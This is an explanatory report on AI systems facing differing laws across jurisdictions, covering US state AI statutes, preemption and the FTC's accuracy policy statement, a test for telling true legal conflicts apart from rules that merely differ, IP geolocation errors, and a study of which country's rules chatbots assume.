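# How AI systems should behave when laws differ from place to place

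## Why one AI system faces many sets of rules

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a driverless car usually works in many places at once, and their laws differ. A jurisdiction is a country, state or city with the power to make and enforce rules. The word also means the reach of that power, so a street in Ohio is outside California's jurisdiction. In the United States, the federal government, the fifty states and their cities can all regulate AI. The states have passed a great deal of AI legislation, but Congress has passed little. Companies therefore face a patchwork, a set of differing state or national rules that apply to one product.

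A hypothetical chatbot with users in every US state and abroad shows how one system can face many sets of rules. The company that builds the chatbot's AI model is the developer. Other companies, called deployers, use the model to serve their own customers or employees. A bank might have it answer questions about accounts, for example, and an app maker might sell it as a companion to talk to. Statutes often give developers and deployers separate duties, and *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures, groups the year's statutes by the duties they put on each. Abroad, the chatbot also comes under other laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, which is still changing. In spring 2026, European negotiators agreed to amend parts of the act before most of its provisions had taken effect, according to *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker from the law firm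 Orrick.

The other case is a hypothetical driverless taxi in Kansas City, where State Line Road follows the border between Kansas and Missouri. Kansas requires a human driver in every driverless-capable vehicle for the 12 months after a company puts such a vehicle into service in the state. Missouri has no rule specific to testing or deploying these vehicles, according to the state-by-state table in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Missouri's ordinary motor code still applies. During that first year, a taxi with an empty driver's seat would break Kansas law by crossing from the Missouri side of the road to the Kansas side.

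Even then the answer depends on the car, because Kansas exempts vehicles without manual controls. A taxi with no steering wheel or pedals could cross without a driver. But such a car may need an exemption from federal safety standards, and the federal government can currently approve no more than 2,500 non-compliant automated vehicles per manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*.

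The Washington area may soon have a real version of the Kansas City problem. Automated vehicles cannot operate without a driver in the District of Columbia, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). Across the river in Virginia, lawmakers were still weighing in November 2026 whether to allow self-driving cars, McCaffrey reported in *Arlington leaders want a say in the future of Waymo in Virginia* (2026).

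Traditionally, federal regulators set safety standards for the vehicle, states license the driver, and local governments regulate the use of their streets. A driverless car makes that division unclear because the vehicle is also the driver. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the result as a free-for-all across every level of government. The Washington, D.C., council was considering a cap on the number of driverless taxis and a tax of 15 cents for every mile they travel.

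A company can handle a border with a geofence, a boundary on a map that switches a feature or behaviour on or off. The Kansas City company could set its software to reject any trip that ends west of the line until the 12 months are up. The chatbot is harder to geofence because its company has to estimate where a user is from clues such as an internet address, whereas a car measures its own position. The law firm Ropes & Gray has suggested that AI models may be easier to geofence than ordinary internet content, but it was discussing how a state might defend its law in court and offered no engineering evidence.

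The federal government can also reduce the patchwork of state laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service notes that this already happens with cars. Once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one. No general federal statute does the same for AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for court challenges to state AI laws, but Ropes & Gray explains that the order cannot displace those laws by itself, and companies must keep obeying them unless a court strikes them down. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork to outlast the November 2026 elections, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

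### Rules for the company, the product and the behaviour

Some rules apply to the company, some to the product, and some to how the system behaves towards a particular person in a particular place. The difference matters to engineers because a company can comply with the first kind without making the system work differently in each state.

Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly regulate the companies that develop them. Most of these laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and often by the developer's revenue as well. In 2025 California and New York passed laws under which the developers must have a safety framework, evaluate the most serious dangers and notify regulators of critical safety incidents, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Illinois legislators then passed a similar bill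 that adds yearly audits by outsiders, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it among enacted laws by August 2026. These duties fall on the developer's staff and give the chatbot no reason to answer differently in Chicago than in Boise. If an auditor finds a fault, the developer can repair the one model that everybody uses.

A product rule determines whether a company may offer the system at all. IIHS reports that New York State allows only the testing of highly automated vehicles, with a licensed driver aboard, while neighbouring Pennsylvania allows deployment. A company that runs driverless taxis in Pennsylvania therefore has to keep them from crossing into New York. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two additional sensors, which Axios says would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only taxis. Changing the software would not make a car without those sensors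 comply, so it would have to stay out of the state.

Behaviour rules govern what the system says or does to somebody. The most active area for such rules is companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California and New York passed laws on them in 2025, and Babwah Brennen found that states enacted 14 more in the first half of 2026, most of which build on those two. The California and New York laws both require a warning that the chatbot is not human. Users in a state with such a law must get the warning, but it is optional elsewhere. Even a deployer that shows everybody the same warning is making a decision about the system's output, which a duty to file reports never requires.

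The same sentence in a statute can work as a product rule for one company and a behaviour rule for another. Most of the health-care AI laws covered in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) prohibit AI from diagnosing patients or making treatment decisions independently. A start-up whose only product is an automated diagnostician can't sell it in a state with such a law. If the law applies to a general chatbot, it would limit certain answers.

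### Why software has more trouble with borders

Makers of physical goods have long dealt with differing state rules, but they can send one version of a paint to California and another to Texas. A chatbot developer typically runs one model for everyone. Another copy of software costs next to nothing, and serving a new state takes no factory, truck or dealer, so a chatbot can reach all fifty states on the day of its release unless somebody takes steps to keep it out. A user can also begin a conversation on the Missouri side of Kansas City and finish it in Kansas. Small companies face this problem early. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a firm with users in twelve states may have to meet twelve separate lists of duties. The actual number depends on how many of those states have passed rules that apply to the firm.

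Driverless taxis fall between paint and chatbots because each car has a known physical location, but one company directs the whole fleet. An order in one state can therefore change how cars drive in others. In November 2026, after a ban in California, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, and three of the five (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) are outside California.

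### How large the US patchwork is

Between January and 1 July 2026, 29 US states enacted 109 AI laws, according to New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The centre separately counted 28 laws on data centres. Ten states that had not yet passed an AI law, including California, were still in session, so the total for the year should rise. In all of 2025, the centre counted 159 AI laws in 46 states.

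Other trackers reported different totals for 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 laws out of 634 bills in 2024. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 number at roughly 100 laws, in 38 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, counted 20.

The counts differ largely because the trackers include different kinds of laws. MultiState includes any law related to AI, and according to its *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, 68 of the year's laws concerned deepfakes, the fabricated images and recordings that AI makes easy to produce. Among bills introduced, the most common theme was the governance of AI in the public sector, with 223 bills, according to University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. A law on how a state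 agency uses AI counts toward a broad total but usually gives the taxi company no new duties. The Future of Privacy Forum tracks only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and focuses on those most likely to create direct compliance work.

Running totals show the same gap. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 bills enacted since 2023, using data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association that keeps databases of state law. Orrick's tracker held more than 200 state laws in spring 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states for 2023 to 2025. For somebody running a chatbot, 27 is a better guide than 276, although it is out of date because it excludes the 14 companion-chatbot laws of 2026. Fourteen states, on this narrow count, is also far fewer than the executive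 order's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" suggests.

None of these totals measures how demanding the rules are. A count of enactments rises even when a state reduces duties. Colorado did this in 2026 with a revision that, as described in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, no longer requires deployers to carry out impact assessments.

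For vehicles, the usual figure is 43 states with automated-vehicle legislation as of June 2026, from the Congressional Research Service, whose Congressional Research Service edition of March credits the database of the National Conference of State Legislatures. That figure covers states that have legislated on the subject in any way. The IIHS table asks a narrower question, whether a state has a law, regulation or policy specific to testing or deployment, and its July 2026 entries add up as follows:

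| What the state's rules allow | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Some form of deployment | 28 |
| Testing only | 8, plus the District of Columbia |
| No specific rule | 14 |

A comparison of the two sources shows that at least seven states have passed laws on automated vehicles that IIHS would not count as rules on testing or deployment. The rules in some of the 28 deployment states would not help a taxi company. Louisiana's cover only commercial motor vehicles, which are mostly heavy trucks and buses, and Virginia's cover only a pilot programme for the crash-cushion trucks that protect road crews.

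An empty row in the table does not mean a state bans robotaxis. Minnesota and Oregon have no specific rule, yet Axios reported that robotaxis were already driving in test mode in Minneapolis and Portland by July 2026, and that both cities were trying to write ordinances to govern them.

The company responsible for making the chatbot or the taxi lawful has to work out which particular duties these totals include. It first separates rules that contradict one another from rules that merely differ, and finds out which jurisdiction's rules apply to a given user or trip. It then chooses whether to use one strict behaviour everywhere, make local versions, or withdraw from a place, and decides what the model should do when a conflict turns up during use. Engineers build the local rules into the software or the car and test them. A taxi company also has to get permission state by state, and every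 company has to work out the cost. Governments then need to consider whether local rollouts produce useful safety evidence, what can be learned so far from the state and city AI laws, and which rules should be national.

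## Telling contradictory rules from rules that merely differ

A company can obey two state rules that merely differ, though doing so may cost money, but if the rules contradict each other, it has to break one or stop the activity that makes both apply. It needs to know which problem it has before it builds anything. People who complain about the patchwork of state laws often treat every difference as a contradiction.

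### A test in four steps

1. Write down who must act under each rule, what triggers the duty, and what the rule requires, forbids and permits.
2. Group the rules that can apply to the same act, such as one conversation, one trip or one hiring decision.
3. For each group, look for one behaviour that satisfies every rule in it while the company goes on offering the product.
4. Sort the differences into additive rules, different settings of the same rule, and true conflicts.

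Step 3 has to check all the rules together because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, three states might each require a long warning on an app's opening screen, which has room for only two. The condition that the company still offer the product also matters, because a company could otherwise satisfy every rule by withdrawing from the market. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a drug maker could comply with conflicting federal and state duties by no longer selling the drug.

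Additive rules require different things, and a company complies by doing all of them. One state might require a chatbot to tell users it is not human, while another requires its developer to hire an auditor.

Laws have different settings when states impose the same duty but choose different numbers, such as a deadline of 15 days or of 72 hours. The company can adopt the strictest common rule, which means doing everywhere what the most demanding state requires. That works only when the settings lie on one scale. If two states required different exact wordings for a warning, neither wording would be stricter. The company could show both warnings, unless either state banned any other wording.

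Two rules truly conflict when obeying one makes it impossible to obey the other. Suppose one state ordered chatbot companies to keep every conversation for a year and another ordered them to delete each one after 30 days. Most conversations would fall under only one of those laws. A group chat between users in the two states could fall under both, leaving the company no lawful option.

A permission cannot truly conflict with a prohibition, because nobody has to use a permission. For example, Missouri lets a taxi drive with an empty driver's seat, while Kansas prohibits this for the first 12 months. A taxi with a driver aboard is legal in both states.

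The Supreme Court relied on the same point in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and private plaintiffs had accused insurers, including reinsurers in London, of conspiring to restrict the liability insurance available to American businesses. The London companies argued that their conduct was legal in Britain, which had its own system for regulating reinsurance, so American courts should decline to hear the claims against them. Justice David Souter, writing for five justices, found no true conflict between the two countries' laws. British law allowed the conduct but did not require it, so the companies could have obeyed both laws by refraining from it.

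Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four, thought this far too narrow. He thought the two countries' laws conflicted because they would decide the same case differently, and that a court should then weigh which country had the stronger claim to regulate. Souter's question is more useful to an engineer because it concerns what a system can do, whereas Scalia's concerns which government should give way. But *Hartford Fire* concerned foreign law and does not settle disputes between two American states or between a state and the federal government.

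Courts ask a similar question about federal and state law. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, cites *PLIVA v. Mensing* as a case where obeying both was impossible. State law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, but federal rules prevented them from changing those labels on their own. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules displaced the state claims. Courts can also strike down a state law that a company can obey along with federal law, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption, and it is not a true conflict in the sense used here.

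### The main state laws, side by side

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on large developers, identified by revenue. In California and New York, the threshold is more than $500 million a year.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when AI played a substantial part in decisions such as hiring or lending. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May, before the original took effect (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination law. It also drops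 the requirements for impact assessments and written risk policies.

Texas took a different approach to discrimination. Its law, HB 149, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent.

| Law | Main duties | Who bears them | Threshold | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Frontier developers; only large ones need a framework | 10²⁶ operations; revenue test for large developers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
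| New York RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours; file ownership details with the state | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same as California | $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus independent audits | Frontier developers; only large ones need audits | 10²⁶ operations; revenue test for large developers | $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted by August 2026 |
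| Colorado SB 24-205 | Avoid algorithmic discrimination; assess impacts; notify consumers | Developers and deployers | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision about a person | $20,000 per violation | Never |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notice before use; after an adverse outcome, offer data correction and human review; document the system for deployers | Deployers for notice and review, developers for documentation | Technology that uses personal data to materially influence decisions in seven fields | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
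| Texas HB 149 | Do not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm or crime | Developers and deployers | No size threshold; intent required | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot cure | 1 January 2026 |

The incident-reporting deadlines differ but don't contradict each other, because a developer can comply in all three states by meeting the shortest deadline for each kind of incident. Reporting within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three, but in an emergency that threatens somebody's life, California's 24-hour limit is the shortest. The strictest common rule therefore combines deadlines from different states, and a developer that followed only New York's could miss California's in an emergency.

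Illinois's audits and the ownership filings in New York and Illinois are extra requirements that don't conflict with California's law. Nothing in that law stops a developer from hiring an auditor or telling another state who owns it. The developer still has to check what counts as an incident in each state and send each report to the right office.

The rules on decisions about people are also mostly compatible. An employer that screens job applicants with AI will have to notify Coloradans beforehand and offer rejected applicants human review. California's privacy rules go further and require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter. The employer could offer notice, review and an opt-out to everybody. Colorado also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. A developer can leave such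 clauses out of its contracts in every state.

The laws of Colorado and Texas come closest to contradicting each other, but a company can comply with both if it chooses the right method. If Colorado's discrimination law covers unequal results that nobody intended, an employer might try to even out its results by setting a lower passing score for one racial group. That could be intentional discrimination in Texas, and it would also raise problems under federal law. The employer could instead remove or reweight a factor for all applicants, which applies the same rule to everyone.

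None of the duties in the table requires something that another forbids.

### The claim that Colorado's law requires deception

The strongest claim of a true conflict came from the federal government. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which President Trump's December 2025 executive order had directed it to write. The statement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) said Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment.

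The FTC reasons that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best output the technology can produce. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal therefore misleads them, whatever its motive, and obeying a state law is no excuse. The FTC argues that federal law displaces any state law that requires this deception. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the theory covers only deliberate design choices. Ordinary factual errors, often called hallucinations, do not violate Section 5 by themselves.

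Suppose a tool ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform. Its developer worries about discrimination claims in Colorado, so it retrains the tool to give less weight to gaps in employment, which are more common among women. If employers still believe the tool ranks applicants purely on predicted performance, the FTC could call the change deceptive.

#### Which Colorado law the FTC means

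The FTC discusses both versions of Colorado's act, but its preemption argument addresses the 2026 replacement. The statement's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act. Inside Privacy (2026) identifies the provision as section 6-1-1707 of SB 26-189, which covers liability for discrimination. The FTC acknowledged Colorado's changes but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

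The FTC would have had a stronger case against the 2024 act, which made avoiding discriminatory outcomes a duty in itself. Section 6-1-1707 applies existing discrimination law to AI-assisted decisions and divides fault between developer and deployer. A developer is not liable when a deployer uses its technology in a way the developer did not intend. The provision may give developers a reason to adjust their models, but it does not order them to change any output or to hide the change. ICLE similarly objected that the FTC was speculating about how a company might respond to a law.

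#### Whether disclosure lets a company obey both

The developer of the hiring tool could reweight employment gaps and tell employers that it has. Colorado does not forbid that explanation, and a customer who knows what the tool is designed to do has not been deceived about it. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. Steptoe reads this as a way to comply with both laws, if the disclosure is clear, prominent and persistent.

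The legal reason, according to Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, is that deception comes from a mismatch between what a company says about its product and what the product does, so the company can fix it by correcting what it says. The two laws are therefore additive under the test above.

It is harder to say what the disclosure should contain. A line in the terms of service would probably not be enough, since the FTC looks at the overall impression a company creates. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) asks whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law, and finds no clear answer. It is also unclear how often a company must repeat the disclosure, or who must make it when a deployer has modified somebody else's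 model. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by describing the actual change, such as the lower weight on employment gaps, and recording the reason for it.

#### What the critics replied

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, wrote that no state law had created the impossible choice that the FTC described. They also argued, against the FTC, that most people expect the products they buy to comply with the law. ICLE also knew of no state AI law that made compliance with Section 5 impossible. This agreement is better evidence than either view alone, because state attorneys general have an interest in defending state laws, while ICLE supports a uniform national AI policy.

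Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three digital-rights groups, reached the same conclusion but objected to the disclosure route. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argued that the FTC would be forcing companies to announce that they put ideology ahead of accuracy, which they consider compelled speech, restricted by the First Amendment. Sayyed shares some of the concern but thinks companies could still comply with both laws, because they can describe their aims voluntarily and in their own words. If a court did bar the FTC from demanding such disclosures, the federal duty would shrink, leaving even less for Colorado's law to contradict.

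Critics accepted part of the FTC's position. Sayyed agreed that neither a company's motive nor its compliance with state law excuses misleading its customers. The developer in the example therefore cannot use Colorado law to justify failing to disclose the change.

The FTC could make a better argument from obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure is not enough to establish an obstacle, and ICLE points out that Section 5 has long coexisted with state consumer-protection laws. The critics seem to have the stronger case, but only a court can settle it. Even if the FTC won and Colorado's law had to give way, the ruling would not show that companies were unable to obey it.

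A true conflict would need a different kind of state law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives the theoretical example of a state that required companies to deceive consumers. A state would come close to that if it ordered developers to adjust their outputs and also banned them from telling customers, neither of which Colorado's law does.

### A count of conflicts in Canada

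Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, broke the AI rules of Canada's federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia into 127 requirements. Of these, 23 overlapped, including duties to tell people about the use of AI and to document how a system works. Etemad found only two potential conflicts and concluded that most of the requirements were additive.

Neither of the two is a true conflict. Federal rules call for peer review of high-impact systems, which Etemad takes to mean outside reviewers, while Ontario emphasises internal governance, and an organisation can do both. Quebec's rules cover every automated decision that uses personal information, so they can demand more than the federal rules do for low-impact systems. An organisation can comply with both by following the stricter one.

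The exact counts may be unreliable, because Etemad gives the federal total as 47 requirements but the seven categories listed under it add up to 57. The SCITUS framework also comes from Etemad's own company, Scitus Solutions, and the case for adopting it is stronger if one set of controls is found to satisfy nearly every rule.

A larger problem is that many of these rules never apply to the same organisation. The federal directive binds federal institutions, Ontario's law binds that province's public bodies, and the Quebec rules in the study concern private companies. A federal immigration office does not have to follow Ontario's law on provincial agencies, so the directive and that law could hardly conflict in practice. Step 2 of the test would remove such pairs before they were compared.

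Some of the rules were also too incomplete to contradict other rules. British Columbia had only unenforceable principles, and Ontario's AI provisions still lacked detailed regulations in July 2026. Conflicts could appear once officials fill in the details. The study is fair evidence that Canadian rules rarely conflict as written, but weaker evidence about what a company working across several provinces will face.

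Etemad also describes four types of conflict that call for a decision by managers as well as a technical fix:

- **Transparency against security.** Publishing the detailed criteria for sorting visa applications could help people to game them. Etemad suggests publishing a system's purpose and overall statistics while protecting the sensitive details.
- **Fairness testing against privacy.** Testing for bias requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which privacy law may restrict an organisation from collecting. It can ask people to volunteer the information, or test on synthetic data.
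- **Competing definitions of fairness.** Several reasonable definitions cannot all hold at once when the groups differ in the outcome that the system predicts.
- **Performance against fairness.** Changing a model to reduce disparities often lowers its overall accuracy, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

These are mostly tensions between goals, and they can arise inside a single jurisdiction. A company with customers only in Quebec could face all four. Privacy and fairness testing could truly conflict if one law required a test on real demographic data and another banned collecting that data. Performance and fairness would truly conflict only if the law set a minimum for each and no available model could meet both.

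The clash between definitions of fairness is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Its error rates are therefore equal, which satisfies a definition of fairness called equalized odds. The results still differ:

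| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved applicants who would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Total approved, out of 100 | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

The model fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. It also fails predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in both groups to repay at the same rate. The lender could equalise the approval rates, but then its error rates would differ between the groups, unless it approved people without regard to whether they would repay.

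Canadian regulations do not tell organisations which definition of fairness to use, according to Etemad, so a lender can choose one and record its reasons. If one law required equal approval rates and another required equal error rates for the same loans, the laws would conflict because no useful model could satisfy both.

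## Finding out which jurisdiction's rules apply

A company needs to know where a user is and which jurisdiction's law governs its dealings with that user. Engineers can estimate the user's location, but which law governs is a legal question, and the answer may depend on where the user lives, where harm occurs or where the company does business. For example, if a Missouri resident uses a chatbot at work in Kansas, a Missouri statute that protects the state's residents might still cover the conversation.

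### Estimating where the user is

The easiest clue to a user's location to obtain is the IP address that arrives with every request. Several firms sell databases that assign a location to each block of addresses. One of them, MaxMind, estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that its products identify the right country 99.8% of the time, the right US state about 80% of the time, and the right US city, to within 50 km, 66% of the time. For states and provinces outside the United States, its *IP geolocation accuracy* gives an accuracy range of 55% to 80%.

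*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four such databases against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of them in the wrong country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, which is too large to show which side of Kansas City a phone is on. Nearly all the mobile observations came from schools in poorer countries, so the error may be smaller on US mobile networks.

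Errors for mobile addresses are large because a database gives one location to a whole block of addresses, while a phone company may use that block across a wide area. About 70% of the mobile blocks in the test spanned more than 100 km. One provider's paid database had the same median mobile error as its free one, 186 km.

Locations also go out of date. *Proximity Features* (2026) reports that Airbnb found about 15% of IP addresses map to different coordinates on different days. Network owners can publish the locations of their own addresses, but *Geoflaw* (Gasser, 2026) found that the published lists conflicted for 3,800 address blocks. For about a quarter of these, no list was authoritative.

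These errors affect users. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains that the social network blocked Mississippi internet addresses in August 2025 because of a state law on age checks. Nine days later, a church volunteer in Shreveport, Louisiana, complained of losing access. The church's connection showed up as Bentonia, Mississippi, according to the forum post *Problems accessing Bluesky social media in Shreveport with Comcast* (2025). One complaint doesn't show how many people had the same problem.

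A phone can find its own position much more precisely, from satellites or nearby Wi-Fi routers, but an app normally needs the user's permission to read it. A record of precise positions can reveal where somebody lives, works and sees a doctor. Refusing permission to an app does not always hide the phone's location from its maker. *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (2026) reports that an iPhone with location services switched off sent Apple the identifier of its Wi-Fi router 97 times in 27 hours. If Apple knew where the router was, it could use the identifier to locate the phone to within tens of metres.

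A company can also use account details or ask the user. The choice depends partly on which fact it needs, since a billing address is better evidence of where somebody lives than of where they are today.

| Signal | What it indicates | Accuracy | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Rough location of the connection | Over 99% for country, about 80% for US state | Fairly low; the company receives it anyway |
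| Satellite or Wi-Fi position | Location of the device | Metres to tens of metres | High; can expose daily movements |
| Account address | Where the user claims to live | Depends on whether the user has updated it | Moderate; can identify a home |
| Payment card | Country of the issuing bank, or a billing address | Weak evidence of current location | Moderate; ties the account to a named person |
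| User's own statement | Whatever the company asks | Depends on honesty | Low if the company asks only for the state |

### How a good locator misplaces so many people

Even if a chatbot's location check is usually right, the chatbot can give a state's local version to many people who live elsewhere. Suppose it has one million users, 4% of them in the state, and the check correctly identifies 95% of those users but wrongly places 2% of everybody else in the state. The chatbot would then give the local version to 19,200 people outside the state, about a third of everyone who receives it.

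Of the 40,000 users in the state, the locator places 38,000 correctly and misses 2,000. It also wrongly places 2% of the other 960,000 users, or 19,200 people, in the state. So 57,200 users get the state's version, and about a third of them are outside the state. The locator still classifies about 98% of all users correctly.

If *p* is the share of users in the state, *c* the share of them that the locator catches and *f* the share of outsiders it wrongly flags, then:

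share of flagged users who are elsewhere = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The result depends heavily on the size of the state. With the same locator and one million users:

| Share of users in the state | Correctly placed | Missed | Wrongly placed | Share of flagged users who are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 4% | 38,000 | 2,000 | 19,200 | 34% |
| 12% | 114,000 | 6,000 | 17,600 | 13% |

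Showing an unnecessary warning to 19,200 people does little harm, but blocking them would lose customers. Bluesky put Mississippi's maximum penalty at $10,000 per user, so under a law like that, the company could face $20 million in fines for the 2,000 missed users unless the law excused honest mistakes. The example also assumes that the locator catches 95% of the state's users, which is optimistic given that MaxMind claims only about 80% accuracy for US states.

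A company could give the state's version to fewer outsiders by requiring two signals to agree. If the second signal had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only 384 outsiders would get that version. But the company would then miss 3,900 people in the state instead of 2,000. Real errors are also rarely independent. For example, somebody who lives just across the border may also have an old billing address in the state.

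### What chatbots assume when nobody names a place

Unless the company passes a location to the model, the model can infer one only from the conversation. It may then treat the language of a question as a sign of which country's rules apply.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested this with 60 short prompts on subjects such as tax, labour rights, health care and pensions. One was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

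The study tested seven models, four from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction; with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise; and with an instruction to give only one answer. That produced 2,520 responses.

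A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each response, recorded which country's rules the response mainly used. A second person labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first annotator on 125. The table gives the percentage of responses that relied on each country's rules.

| Instruction | Developers | Language | US | China | Another single jurisdiction | Several | None in particular |
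|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Be helpful | US | English | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Be helpful | US | Chinese | 1.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
| Be helpful | Chinese | English | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
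| Be helpful | Chinese | Chinese | 1.7 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The language of the question mattered more than the developer's nationality. US-developed models used US rules in fewer than 1% of their answers to Chinese prompts, and Chinese-developed models used China's rules in about 3% of their answers to English ones. All seven models showed the same tendency under all three conditions.

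Telling the models to give one answer made them commit to one. Across all seven models, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts then used US rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Asking for a direct and concise answer did not have this effect, so the problem seems to come from ruling out a comparison or a general answer. A deployer that tells its chatbot never to hedge could cause the same problem.

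The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is uncertain. For US-developed models with no added instruction, prompting in Chinese raised the use of China's rules by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65. The audit can't separate the effect of language from small differences in translation or from hidden instructions that a provider may add. Its prompts were bare phrases, but people asking for help often mention a city, an agency or a currency.

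*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate than the audit when it tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on English questions that people had actually put to chatbots. About 9% of the answers defaulted to a US perspective without good reason, and 13% did when the models could search the web. Many of the questions had nothing to do with law, so these figures do not contradict the audit's.

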